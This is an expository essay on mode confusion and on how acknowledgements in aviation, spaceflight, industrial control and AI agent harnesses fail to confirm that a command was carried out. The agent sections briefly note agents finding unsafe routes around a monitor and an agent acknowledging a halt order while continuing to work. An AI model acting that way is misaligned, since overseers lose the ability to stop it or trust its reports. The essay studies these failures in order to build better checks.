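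A simulator trial with pilots could easily miss this sequence, because it occurs only if the pilot makes the adjustment during the short period when the aircraft is levelling off. Rushby argues that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than a partial test of the real system. His evidence comes from the design of computer hardware and communication protocols, not cockpits. He recommends using model checking alongside trials with pilots.

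### Repairing the display or the machine

A light that is on exactly when a level-off is armed would prevent this error, provided the pilot looks at it before every adjustment. The light goes out when the aircraft starts levelling off. A pilot who sees that it is out correctly expects the new climb to have no limit and can arm the level-off again.

Engineers can also change the machine. Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They suggested keeping the level-off armed until the aircraft is holding the chosen altitude. When Rushby put that change into his model, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot pressed the altitude hold button during the climb, the machine would now cancel the armed level-off, but the user model would still have it armed.

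Rushby corrected this, and the next search found another problem. Pressing the arming button a second time normally cancels the level-off, but if the pilot did this after altitude capture had begun, the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby changed the machine to ignore the button during altitude capture. The search then covered all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement. Each search took no more than a quarter of a second, so a designer could check every proposed repair for new problems.

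Rushby then added a light like the one described above and a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the level-off could flip at any time. As long as the pilot reset that belief to match the light before each action, the models matched after every action.

Rushby considered disagreements at other times unimportant, but this seems to understate the risk. A pilot who wrongly remembers arming the level-off may touch nothing, and so never look at the light, until the aircraft has climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

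Pilots can also change a mode without knowing it. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to climb mode while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. Neither pilot noticed the slow climb until an alert sounded 250 feet above their cruising altitude. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) cites an Australian survey of 1,268 pilots in which 73% said they had inadvertently selected a wrong mode.

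### What a clean result proves

If the search finishes without finding a disagreement, no sequence of the modelled events can produce one, given these two models and this definition of agreement. The search can include physically impossible sequences, such as an aircraft reaching an altitude before nearing it. These extra sequences may cause false alarms, but they can't make the search miss a disagreement.

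The result does not prove that the machine model matches the aircraft. Rushby's aim was to explain the method, and he wrote that he did not know whether his model accurately described a real DC-9 or MD-88.

Analysing the design also doesn't prove that pilots hold the assumed user model. Analysts can derive one from training manuals, but pilots may have forgotten what they learned or never understood it. Mauro and colleagues found that airline pilots' ability to explain the automation's surprising behaviour varied widely between situations.

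The proof for the light also assumes that pilots look, but the eye-tracking studies found that they often don't. The MD-88 already showed the same information as the light, in the window where "ALT" disappeared. In Rushby's model, the pilot also reads the light and acts in a single step, so the mode cannot change in between. But in the simulator, the mode changed a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. A captain who had checked the window just before reaching for the wheel could still have missed the change.

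A disagreement is easier to interpret than a result that shows none, because it comes with a specific sequence of events that engineers can try on the real design or in a simulator.

Model checking also works on larger designs, if analysts leave out most of the detail. Rushby's model uses events for being near the chosen altitude and reaching it, instead of tracking altitude in feet. Joshi and colleagues analysed a realistic description of the mode logic in a flight guidance system, which calculates steering commands for the autopilot.

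Researchers wanted to find every way the system could enter ROLL, a default mode that pilots never select directly. They began with 19 known ways and used a model checker and a theorem prover, a program for constructing formal proofs, to look for exceptions and omissions. The tools found two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the design had not produced a complete list. Pilots and engineers could then review the list for transitions likely to confuse a crew.

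### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS worked by moving the stabiliser, a large surface on the tail that can push the nose up or down. On the previous model, the 737NG, an electric motor moved the stabiliser, which is called trimming, on command from the pilots' thumb switches, the autopilot or another automatic system called speed trim. If the motor trimmed the wrong way, the pilot could stop it by moving the control column in the opposite direction, which triggered a cut-off switch under the cockpit floor. The switch worked in both directions and for every source of commands.

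MCAS was meant to push the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so the floor switch would have stopped it. The original MAX design therefore disabled that switch whenever MCAS was trimming nose down. In *Models of Human-Automation Systems*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues (2024) drew the NG and MAX trim systems as state machines, using the NG to represent the mental model that an experienced 737 pilot would bring to the MAX. Rushby had suggested comparing two Airbus types in a similar way to identify what pilots should learn when changing aircraft.

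The comparison shows where the models differ. On the MAX, pulling the column back during nose-down trim stopped the trim motor if the autopilot or speed trim had commanded the movement, but not if MCAS had. Because nothing in the cockpit showed which system was responsible, even a pilot who understood the rules correctly could not predict what the aircraft would do, though its designers could. The cruise control had the same problem.

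Barshi and colleagues identified two other weaknesses:

- Moving the column against nose-up trim always stopped the motor, whichever system had commanded it. They consider this difference between up and down confusing in itself, and do not think that showing MCAS's commands on a display would solve it.
- MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, paused for five seconds after reaching its target, and could then start again. It had no limit on repetitions. The stabiliser could therefore move so far that the pilots were no longer strong enough to counter it by hand, and nothing warned them that they were approaching that point.

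In the first crash, that of Lion Air flight 610, the crew did not know that MCAS existed. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes how the captain kept the aircraft flying through 21 MCAS activations by using the thumb switch, which stopped MCAS. He then handed control to the first officer without mentioning how much he had been trimming. The first officer did not trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

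The trim analysis covers only part of what the crew faced. Their confusion began at take-off, before MCAS activated, when a false stall warning started shaking the captain's control column. The crew then received alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after both accidents, when they already knew which part of the aircraft to examine. They argue that designers could use the same method in advance and respond with a clear mode indication, an alert or training. The exception for MCAS was deliberate, so the information needed for the comparison existed during design. It is much less certain that engineers would have chosen to compare this part of an airliner out of the many they could have examined.

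### Which parts of an AI agent have a transition table

A language model has no transition table like an autopilot's, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from mode logic written by engineers. It generates each action from all the text it has been given, including instructions, earlier messages and the results of tool calls. This usually involves some randomness, so the same command in the same situation can lead to different actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, identifies this randomness and the open-ended length of agents' plans as obstacles to formal verification.

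An analyst could treat every possible text as a state, but there would be far too many to search. Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), there are 10^5,000 possible texts of only 1,000 tokens. An agent's text also has no variable for whether the model will still follow an instruction it received an hour ago, whereas the autopilot's description has one for whether a level-off is armed.

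Researchers can build an approximate transition table by observing an agent. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes how to extract compact state machines from records of which step directly followed which. These machines can help predict an agent's next step or give early warning of failure. But a missing transition may only mean that nobody has observed it yet, so searching the extracted machine cannot prove that the agent will never make that transition.

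The harness is ordinary software, and its designers can give it explicit states. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for long engineering simulations, has a planning stage in which the agent moves between a state for drafting and one for asking the engineer. Once the engineer approves the plan, the agent moves to a state called ACCEPT. An analyst could list every route to ACCEPT and check that each includes an approval. This check is of little use unless the harness itself records the approval instead of relying on the model's report of it.

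An analyst could also add a user model. During execution, MarkovSim's agent checks each step and consults the engineer when it needs help. An engineer who has just approved the plan might expect to approve each step too, and so mistake the agent's silence for waiting. This confusion arises from the harness's transitions, so an analyst could find it without modelling the language model, whose behaviour within each state would remain unpredictable.

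Permission settings can also cause such surprises. *Agenra* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may delete object A once and object B once. Suppose someone widens the permission for B to cover either object. If the system always uses the first permission that fits, deleting A may use up the wider permission and leave only the one for A, so the agent can't delete B. Widening a permission can therefore block a legitimate task, although an operator would expect it only to allow more.

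*Agenra* introduces a permission language that tracks used permissions and past approvals. Its analysis searches a finite model of the workflow for forbidden sequences of actions and for useful sequences that can still finish. The researchers proved properties of this analysis in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They also used the actual tools to replay the sequences that the analysis found.

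The rules still have to express what the operator meant. In *FAVA* (2026), a language model translates the task into a structured list of permissions. Ordinary code turns the list into a graph, and a logic solver decides whether to authorise the actions. The solver can apply the permissions exactly, but it cannot correct a translation that misrepresents the task. Such errors can be common. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning, though it did not test FAVA's format.

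A correct permission check also can't ensure that the agent carries out the command. The evidence here is a single study, described by Dantas and colleagues, of agents handling transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

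## How commands are acknowledged in aviation and spaceflight

Even in a design with no hidden mode changes, a command can get lost or change on its way to the automation. Air traffic controllers and spacecraft controllers use acknowledgements to find out how far each command got. A spacecraft receives its commands directly, but an instruction to an airliner passes through a pilot, who must hear it, agree to it and enter it correctly, and no single acknowledgement covers all three steps.

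### Spoken readback

When a controller radios "descend flight level two four zero", meaning about 24,000 feet, the pilot repeats the instruction with the flight's call sign and the controller listens for mistakes. A correct readback confirms that the pilot received the right instruction. If the pilot repeats a wrong value and the controller misses the error, both may believe they agree.

Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, examined ten hours of radio traffic with aircraft cruising between airports. Pilots read back nine of 1,169 instructions (0.77%) incorrectly. Eight of the errors involved radio frequencies and one an altitude. Controllers missed two of the nine (22%). A 1993 study of similar traffic found almost the same error rate, 0.76%, and controllers missed 11% of those errors. The newer sample contains too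 few errors for the difference between 11% and 22% to mean much.

The figures look much worse near busy airports. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 50 hours of radio traffic at five of the busiest US approach control facilities. About 6% of readbacks contained an error, and controllers corrected only 58 of the 723 errors.

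Part of the gap comes from how Prinzo and colleagues scored readbacks. They counted a readback as wrong if the pilot left out an item such as a digit, a reference point or the word "heading", and omissions made up 64% of the errors. With looser scoring, the error rate fell to 1.3%. But controllers corrected only 46 of 243 substitutions, where the pilot replaced one item with another. Some of these changed only a word, but others changed a number.

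The same team later studied 51 hours of heavy traffic between airports. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) reports that 4.0% of 3,799 readbacks contained substituted or reordered items. Pilots answered about 3% of messages with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", which gives the controller no values to check, and left nearly 4% unanswered.

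Long messages cause more errors. In the approach control study, pilots made errors reading back about 4% of messages that covered one topic, such as a heading, and 26% of those that covered four. Prinzo and colleagues recommend no more than three topics per message.

When a pilot reads back an instruction incorrectly and the controller misses the error, an incident rarely follows. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated that US airport towers have one runway incursion, an aircraft on a runway without authorisation, for every 163,000 readback errors that controllers miss. The estimate is the product of several rough figures and covers only runway incursions. The risk is low partly because a pilot who repeats a wrong value may have heard the right one and misspoken.

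Software could check readbacks too, but it would have to identify which differences from the instruction matter. Chen and colleagues found that controllers often let pilots reorder or leave out parts of a taxi instruction when the meaning was clear. Language models may handle this variation better. In examples from *SCOPE* (2026), a language model caught a pilot reading back heading 330 as "30", which another component had accepted. It also accepted a correct readback that the other component had rejected because of its wording. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (2026) grades errors by their consequences, so it counts a missing heading as harmful but not a hesitant "ehm".

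Even a perfect check of the readback covers only what the pilot said, and a pilot can repeat one altitude correctly and then select another. In *Level busts*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority warns pilots to enter the clearance they receive rather than the one they expect.

### Text messages and timers

Controller–pilot data link communications (CPDLC) let a controller send a written instruction to one aircraft. The aircraft's equipment can automatically return a logical acknowledgement, which shows that the message has arrived in a usable form but not that a pilot has read it.

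The pilot then chooses a reply. WILCO means "will comply", UNABLE is a refusal, and STANDBY is a request for more time. EASA's *CS ACNS.B.DLS.B1.070 CPDLC uplink messages* (2022), part of the European certification rules, requires equipment to be able to send all three as well as the logical acknowledgement. The pilot sends WILCO before the aircraft carries out the instruction, so the reply confirms only that the pilot has agreed to comply.

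The ground system tracks whether an exchange is still open. FAA's *En Route Controller Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC)* specifies which messages need a reply and which replies are valid. A closed exchange doesn't mean that the pilot accepted the command, because a refusal closes it just as a WILCO ("will comply") does. With FANS 1/A, a common type of equipment, an ERROR message can sometimes close it too.

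Timers show the controller when an expected response is overdue. The industry standard ED-110/DO-280 gives the pilot 100 seconds to reply, and a STANDBY starts another 100 seconds. If the ground system also times the logical acknowledgement, a missing acknowledgement probably means a fault in the link or the equipment. If the acknowledgement arrives but the pilot's reply doesn't, the crew may not have dealt with the message. The controller can then call by radio.

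Voice communication has no timer for replies. In the Kansas City recordings, pilots did not immediately answer 8% of the instructions to change frequency, so controllers had to try again. One reply took 8 minutes and 20 seconds, and seven replies had still not come when the hour-long samples ended.

Some have proposed equipment that automatically sends STANDBY if a timer expires before a pilot or controller answers. This would keep the exchange open, but the sender could no longer treat STANDBY as evidence that a person had seen the message.

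A reply timer also doesn't stop a crew from acting on an instruction that spent too long in the network. Some aircraft have a separate latency monitor, which compares a message's age with a set limit. According to OPSGROUP's *New CPDLC procedure on the NAT*, North Atlantic controllers tell the crew of every connected aircraft entering their area to set this limit. They can't tailor the message to each aircraft type, so it also goes to aircraft that have no monitor. A controller therefore can't assume that the equipment will detect a late instruction.

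Text prevents mishearing, but Lennertz and colleagues note that a controller can still send the wrong clearance and a pilot can misread the right one. A readback exposes a misreading better than WILCO does, because a pilot who reads heading 330 as 300 would repeat the wrong heading aloud but send the same WILCO either way. Equipment that loads the clearance directly into the aircraft's systems reduces this risk, because the pilot doesn't have to retype it.

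### Seeing which altitude the crew selected

Controllers can also receive data on what the crew entered. An aircraft's transponder, the radio that answers radar signals, can transmit the altitude selected on the mode control panel. IFALPA's *Downlink of pilot selected levels* (2019), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, describes ground systems that compare this value with the cleared altitude and alert the controller if they differ. The check can catch a wrong entry before the aircraft reaches the wrong altitude, even if the crew's readback was correct.

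Use of this data in London began in December 2005, according to Swanwick Terminal Control's *Strategies for Level Bust Reduction in London Terminal Control*. A level bust occurs when an aircraft departs from its cleared altitude. In a ten-day trial in 2006, the UK air traffic service, NATS, recorded 1,454 actual or potential level busts, according to the air traffic safety magazine *Hindsight* (2010). NATS had about 400 known level busts in a whole year, or about 11 every ten days, so nearly all the events in the trial were probably errors that someone corrected in time.

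The trial shows how many errors there were to catch, but its total doesn't separate errors revealed by the selected-altitude display from those a controller heard in a readback. The yearly figures also show no clear improvement. Learmount, an aviation journalist, reported an average of more than 400 level busts a year in the UK between 1998 and 2002, before London had the data, and the later figure was about 400. Changes in traffic and reporting could hide an improvement. The evidence that the downlink exposes wrong entries is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has reduced level busts.

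Downlinked data can also fail to show that an aircraft is not following a command. ICAO's *The Problem of Low Efficiency of Vertical Intent Flag in DAPs* describes a December 2019 case in which a controller cleared an aircraft to descend from 8,400 metres to 8,100. The pilot selected 8,100 correctly but set a rate of climb instead of a rate of descent, and the aircraft climbed. The mismatch alert gave no advance warning because the selected altitude matched the cleared one.

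The MD-88 crew in "Oops, it didn't arm" had also selected the right altitude before their autopilot cancelled the level-off. A selected altitude is only a target, and the active mode determines whether the aircraft will fly to it. An aircraft can also level off at the wrong height with the right altitude selected if its altimeter has the wrong pressure setting. London's controllers therefore have tools that use the crew's pressure setting, which the transponder also transmits.

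### Counting commands on the way to a spacecraft

Commands to a spacecraft travel in blocks of data called frames. Interference can destroy a frame, and resending one that did arrive could make the spacecraft carry out a command twice. A numbering scheme called Communications Operation Procedure-1 (COP-1) guards against both problems. It works with the link protocol in CCSDS's *TC Space Data Link Protocol* (2021), a standard from an international committee of space agencies. ECSS (2021) adopted COP-1 for European missions with some modifications.

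The receiver on the spacecraft stores V(R), the number of the next frame it expects. It accepts a frame only if the frame's number N(S) equals V(R), and then updates its count:

V(R) ← (V(R) + 1) mod 256.

Suppose V(R) is 42 and frame 42 gets lost. When frame 43 arrives, the receiver detects the gap, discards the frame and requests retransmission. A short status report in the telemetry carries this request and the number 42 to the ground, which resends frame 42 and every frame after it.

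If frame 42 arrived but the status report got lost, the ground system resends frame 42 when its timer runs out. By then V(R) is 43, so the receiver discards the repeat. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2013) describes the result as delivery in the original order, without omission or duplication.

This protection applies only to frames. If a controller sees no response and issues the same command again, the new frame gets a new number and the spacecraft may carry out the command twice. COP-1 also has an expedited service that doesn't retransmit lost frames. The receiver "accepts" frames without checking whether the commands inside make sense, which is left to the on-board software.

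### One telecommand, report by report

The request verification service in ECSS (2016), the European packet standard, can report on each stage after a command reaches the on-board software. For example, one request, or telecommand, contains two instructions for a spacecraft's heater controller: set the target temperature to 20 °C, then switch the heater on. The ground has asked for every success report, and the service reports progress after each instruction.

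| Stage | What has happened if it succeeds | Success report | Failure report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | The request has reached the program that will execute it | None | TM(1,10) |
| Acceptance | The program has found the request intact and the heater service available | TM(1,1) | TM(1,2) |
| Start | The service has recognised the device and both commands | TM(1,3) | TM(1,4) |
| Progress | The service has sent an instruction to the heater controller | TM(1,5) | TM(1,6) |
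| Completion | The service has sent both instructions without a transmission error | TM(1,7) | TM(1,8) |

If all goes well, the ground receives TM(1,1) for acceptance, TM(1,3) for the start of execution, a TM(1,5) for each instruction and TM(1,7) for completion. TM(1,7) shows only that the software finished its part. To check that the equipment responded, the controller still needs a reading of electrical current or temperature, just as a factory operator may need a valve's position switch.

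Now suppose the connection to the heater controller fails during the first instruction and recovers before the second. The acceptance and start reports arrive as before. The service detects the transmission error on the first instruction, but the standard requires it to send every valid instruction, so it still sends the second, and the heater switches on with its old target temperature.

The ground then receives TM(1,8), which identifies the first instruction as the one that failed and gives an error code. Depending on the mission's settings, a separate TM(1,6) may arrive first. The heater is running, so "failed" does not mean that nothing happened. Sending the whole request again might be harmless here, but could be dangerous if the second instruction had fired a thruster. The failure report is only required to include the first failed instruction, so the controller should check the effects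 of later instructions separately.

Spacecraft send success reports only if the ground requests them, which reduces telemetry. If the ground doesn't request them, a failed command can look successful when its failure report is lost. The standard also doesn't require every program that executes commands to report on their execution.

ECSS's draft revision, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024), adds running counts of requests that passed or failed routing, acceptance, start and completion. If the count of failures rises but no failure report arrives, the controller knows that a report is missing. In October 2025, the European Space Agency's Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025), in *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*, still described the revision as upcoming. That month, ECSS (2025) published a revision of its companion standard on operating spacecraft, partly to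 align it with the packet standard.

### The costs of acknowledgement

Acknowledgements take up time and attention. In the Kansas City recordings, frequency changes and the check-ins that followed occupied the channel for about two of the ten hours, including time spent waiting for replies. The channel was busiest during heavy traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots were most likely to need it for their own requests.

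Text messages can free the voice channel by allowing silent transfers, in which a pilot moves to a new frequency without checking in by voice. But the spoken check-in shows the next controller that the pilot is on the right frequency. Lennertz and colleagues report fears that silent transfers could lead to more losses of contact, although New Zealand, Australia and Canada have used them successfully for years. If pilots have to confirm their altitude by text instead, silent transfers could also take more work than voice check-ins.

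Frequent acknowledgements can also become automatic. Airline pilots in the callout study usually announced a mode change without looking at the label, and a pilot could send WILCO with as little attention. Requiring more replies would strengthen this habit. A readback is harder to give without listening because the pilot has to repeat the values.

The most serious mistake is to treat an acknowledgement as confirmation that the command was carried out. An AI agent can also acknowledge an order to halt and then keep working. The table shows how much each message confirms.

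| Message | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readback | The pilot repeated the right instruction | Whether the crew will enter and follow it |
| Logical acknowledgement | The message reached the aircraft's equipment | Whether a pilot has read it |
| STANDBY from a pilot | The pilot has seen the message and wants more time | Whether the pilot will comply |
| UNABLE | The pilot has refused the instruction | What the aircraft will do instead |
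| WILCO | The pilot has promised to comply | Whether the pilot read the values correctly and will act on them |
| Matching selected altitude | The panel is set to the cleared altitude | Whether the active mode will take the aircraft there |
| COP-1 status report | Numbered frames before the next expected one arrived | Whether the software will accept the commands inside |
| Successful acceptance, TM(1,1) | The request passed the program's acceptance checks | Whether execution will start |
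| Successful start, TM(1,3) | Execution has begun | Whether it will finish |
| Successful progress, TM(1,5) | One step has succeeded | Whether later steps will succeed |
| Successful completion, TM(1,7) | The service has finished without detecting an error | Whether the equipment produced the intended effect, and whether it lasts |
| Failed completion, TM(1,8) | The service detected a failure | Which parts of the command still took effect |

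## How industrial control checks that equipment obeyed

A spacecraft's software can correctly report that it has finished running the command to switch on a heater, even though the heater stays cold. Refineries, power stations and electricity networks have the same problem with thousands of valves, pumps and switches, most of them out of sight of the control room. Their engineers use separate sensors, timers and regular tests to find out whether the equipment moved.

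### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and a relief valve opened to let steam out. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and the reactor began to lose cooling water. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The leak continued for more than two hours, until the crew shut the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe. By then the reactor core was severely damaged.

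The utility had installed the light after the relief valve stuck open at the same reactor about a year earlier. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, noted that this kind of light showed only whether the electromagnet that operates the valve (the solenoid) had power. Relief valves at plants from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had stuck open three times in about 150 uses. A light that showed only the signal would therefore have matched the valve's actual position about 98% of the time, so crews had little reason to distrust it.

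Other instrument readings suggested that the valve was open. The pressure in the reactor was falling while the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank the valve sat on. Most leaks would lower both, but an opening at the top of the pressuriser draws water up into it. The pipe beyond the valve was also hot, and pressure was rising in the tank that collected the escaping steam and water.

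The crew had reasons to discount or miss each of these signs. The pipe had been running hot for weeks because of a small leak. The gauges for the collecting tank were on the back of the control panel. Operators had learned to worry about overfilling the pressuriser, so when its level rose, they cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons per minute to less than 100. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the water running.

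A crew at Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, had faced a stuck relief valve in September 1977 and shut the block valve after about 20 minutes. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. The emergency procedure at Three Mile Island did not explain that the leak would continue until someone closed the block valve.

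### Milford Haven, 1994

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that a control valve was shut while the control system indicated it was open.

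The valve was on the outlet of a vessel that the plant kept filling. Once the vessel was full, liquid flowed into the relief pipework, which leads to the flare where the refinery burns off unwanted gas. The liquid overfilled a drum on the way to the flare, and a corroded pipe broke.

The valve indication was wrong, but the operators could in principle have detected this by comparing flows. If liquid keeps entering a vessel and the level keeps rising, liquid must be leaving more slowly than it enters, whatever the valve display shows. HSE found that the control screens did not give operators the process overview they needed. It also blamed poor maintenance of plant and instruments, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

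### Measuring position at the equipment

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required nuclear plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room (NRC, *Task II.D*). The usual method is to mount switches that the valve's moving parts press at each end of their travel. The switches have their own wires to the control room, so a signal to close the valve can't light the "closed" lamp by itself.

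With one switch at each end, the control system can also detect some faults in the switches:

| "Open" switch | "Closed" switch | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | The valve is open |
| Off | On | The valve is closed |
| Off | Off | The valve is part-way, or a switch or wire has failed |
| On | On | At least one switch is stuck or miswired |

If a valve has only a "closed" switch and that switch sticks on, every later attempt to close the valve will look successful. Adding an "open" switch exposes this fault as soon as the valve is fully open, because both switches are then on. But if the "open" switch sticks on and the valve drifts half shut, the display still shows an open valve.

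A more serious weakness is that both switches may measure the wrong part. In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had shut down a reactor for refuelling and were starting one of its two cooling loops. The Tennessee Valley Authority's *Licensee Event Report 259/2010-003-02* (2012) reports that the control room lights showed a valve in the loop as open, but the instruments showed no flow. The operators stopped the pump after 110 seconds and used the other loop.

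A motor in this valve moves a stem, which lifts the disc that blocks the flow. The disc had come off the stem and wedged in the closed position. The lights correctly showed that the motor had reached its open position.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which runs the plant, traced the break to threads that had been undersized since the valve was made in the late 1960s. Investigators inferred that the disc had separated from the stem before November 2008, because measurements of the motor showed none of the extra force needed to pull a disc off its seat. The valve was last confirmed to work in March 2009, so it may have been blocked for up to 19 months.

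During that time, the valve's indicator lights showed it open in normal operation. The water in the pipe was still, as expected, so no flow reading could contradict the lights. KUNC's *Regulators Say Problem At Ala. Nuclear Plant Was Of 'High Safety Significance'* (2011) reports that the fault did not endanger the public, but that the NRC gave it its most serious rating, red, because some accidents would have required that valve to cool the reactor.

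Other valves can fail in the same way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Broken Valve in Emergency System at LaSalle Nuclear Plant* describes a valve whose motor could turn the stem while the detached disc stayed shut. NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 04, 2025* (2025) records manufacturing faults linked to a broken valve stem, again at Browns Ferry.

It's hard to tell how common wrong indications are. In the mid-1980s the NRC commissioned a search of a database of plants' event reports and judged wrong indications too rare to justify relying only on checks made at the valve itself. But such a search can count only the errors that someone noticed, and the one at Browns Ferry could have stayed hidden much longer if the plant hadn't needed that cooling loop.

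An engineering code requires someone to watch each remotely indicated valve on site at least once every two years, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC also wants plants to compare the indicator lights with other evidence. The comparison matters because someone watching the Browns Ferry valve from outside could have seen the stem move normally.

Flow is better evidence than the position of a valve's stem. EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, sponsored work on sensors that detect the sound of steam passing through a relief valve. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports tests on six types of valve under simulated plant conditions. The noise was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut. Such a sensor on the relief valve at Three Mile Island would have detected the escaping steam regardless of the solenoid's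 state. It couldn't check a valve like the one at Browns Ferry in normal operation unless someone started the flow, because no water moves through the pipe in either position.

### Alarms for disagreement

Operators can't keep comparing every command with the equipment's actual position, so control systems do it for them. A discrepancy alarm starts a timer when the operator issues a command and sounds if the equipment doesn't reach the commanded position before the time runs out. If a valve normally takes 20 seconds to close, engineers might allow 30. A shorter limit would cause false alarms whenever cold or wear slowed the valve slightly, and a longer one would give the operator less time to respond.

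The operator can't tell from the alarm alone whether the valve has failed to respond or is responding late. The position readings over the next few seconds may show which. Many systems also record how long each successful operation takes, so that maintenance staff can spot a valve that is getting slower before it exceeds the time limit. Systems can also compare the commanded and measured positions when there is no new command, to detect a valve that moves on its own.

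The system should compare the valve's position with the command the operator issued. If the valve's local controller instead compares the position with the last command it received, it won't detect a command lost on the way, because the old position still matches the old command.

A discrepancy alarm also depends on the position reading. At Milford Haven, an alarm that used the false "open" indication would have stayed silent, because the operators wanted the valve open. Comparing the flow into and out of the vessel would have been a better check, although flow meters can also fail, and an attacker may be able to forge their readings.

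### Too many alarms

A single fault can set off many discrepancy alarms. For example, if a plant loses the compressed air that moves its valves, dozens of alarms may go off within the same minute as valves fail to reach their commanded positions. Each alarm is correct, but the operator has to work out that they share one cause.

More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. According to the Kemeny Commission, the plant's designers had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. At Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two seconds. At that rate, nobody can read an alarm, decide what it means and act on it before several more arrive.

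Engineers can rank alarms by urgency, group those with a common cause, and suppress those that a known event explains. If a pump is off on purpose, for instance, the operator doesn't need an alarm for low flow downstream. But suppression rules might also hide an alarm that has a different cause. Designers also have to limit how many alarms they create, because putting a discrepancy alarm on every valve, though it makes each valve easier to check on an ordinary day, could make the plant harder to understand in an emergency.

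### Confirming a command in two steps

An operator who opens the wrong circuit breaker in an electricity network can cut off a town or endanger a crew working on a line. Many networks therefore use select-before-operate commands. The control centre first sends a message that names the breaker and the intended action. The equipment at the substation checks that it can accept the command, reserves the breaker so that nobody else can operate it, and replies. The control centre sends the order to operate only after it receives this reply. The order must match the selection and arrive before a time limit expires.

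This protects against a message corrupted on the way and against two operators controlling the same breaker at once. It also gives the operator a chance to notice a mistake, unless the software sends both messages after a single click to save time. The reply can't expose an error in the wiring or the address list. If the address for breaker 7 leads to breaker 8, the selection and the reply will agree, and breaker 8 will open.

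Remote-control protocols also send confirmations after a command, much like the staged reports from a spacecraft. The table shows a typical exchange under IEC 60870-5-104, an international standard for controlling substations over a network.

| Message | Sender | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Control centre | |
| Confirmation of the selection | Substation | The equipment has reserved the breaker |
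| Execute | Control centre | |
| Activation confirmation | Substation | The equipment has accepted the order |
| Change of position, marked as the result of a remote command | Substation | The breaker's position contacts have changed |
| Activation termination | Substation | The equipment considers the command finished |

A confirmation can also be negative, for instance when someone has switched the breaker to local control for maintenance. The mark on the position message links the message to a remote command. This helps with a problem Armitage and Kalicharan raised about spacecraft, that a measured change might have a cause other than the command.

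The meaning of a "termination" message depends on how engineers set up the equipment. Some devices send it after the breaker has reached its new position, and others as soon as they finish sending the electrical pulse that should move it. An operator who doesn't know which kind is installed is safer relying on the position message. That message can also be wrong, because the contacts that report position may follow the breaker's mechanism rather than the parts that carry the current. If current was flowing before the command to open, a current reading on the line provides a further check.

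### Turning silence into an alarm

All these checks need a working controller and connection. If either fails, the operator's screen may keep displaying the last values it received, so a plant that has stopped responding can look like it is running steadily.

A watchdog timer detects a stalled controller. It is a counter, usually in separate hardware, that the control program must keep resetting before it reaches zero. If the program hangs, the counter runs out, and the watchdog restarts the controller or puts its outputs into a safe state. A heartbeat does a similar job across a network. One device sends a short message at regular intervals, and another raises an alarm if the messages stop.

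Requiring more missed heartbeats before the alarm sounds reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose a device sends one heartbeat every second and the network randomly loses 1% of them. If three misses in a row trigger the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.01³ each second, which works out to roughly one every 12 days. Requiring five misses would reduce this to about one in 300 years and delay a real alarm by only two seconds. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so false alarms would be more frequent.

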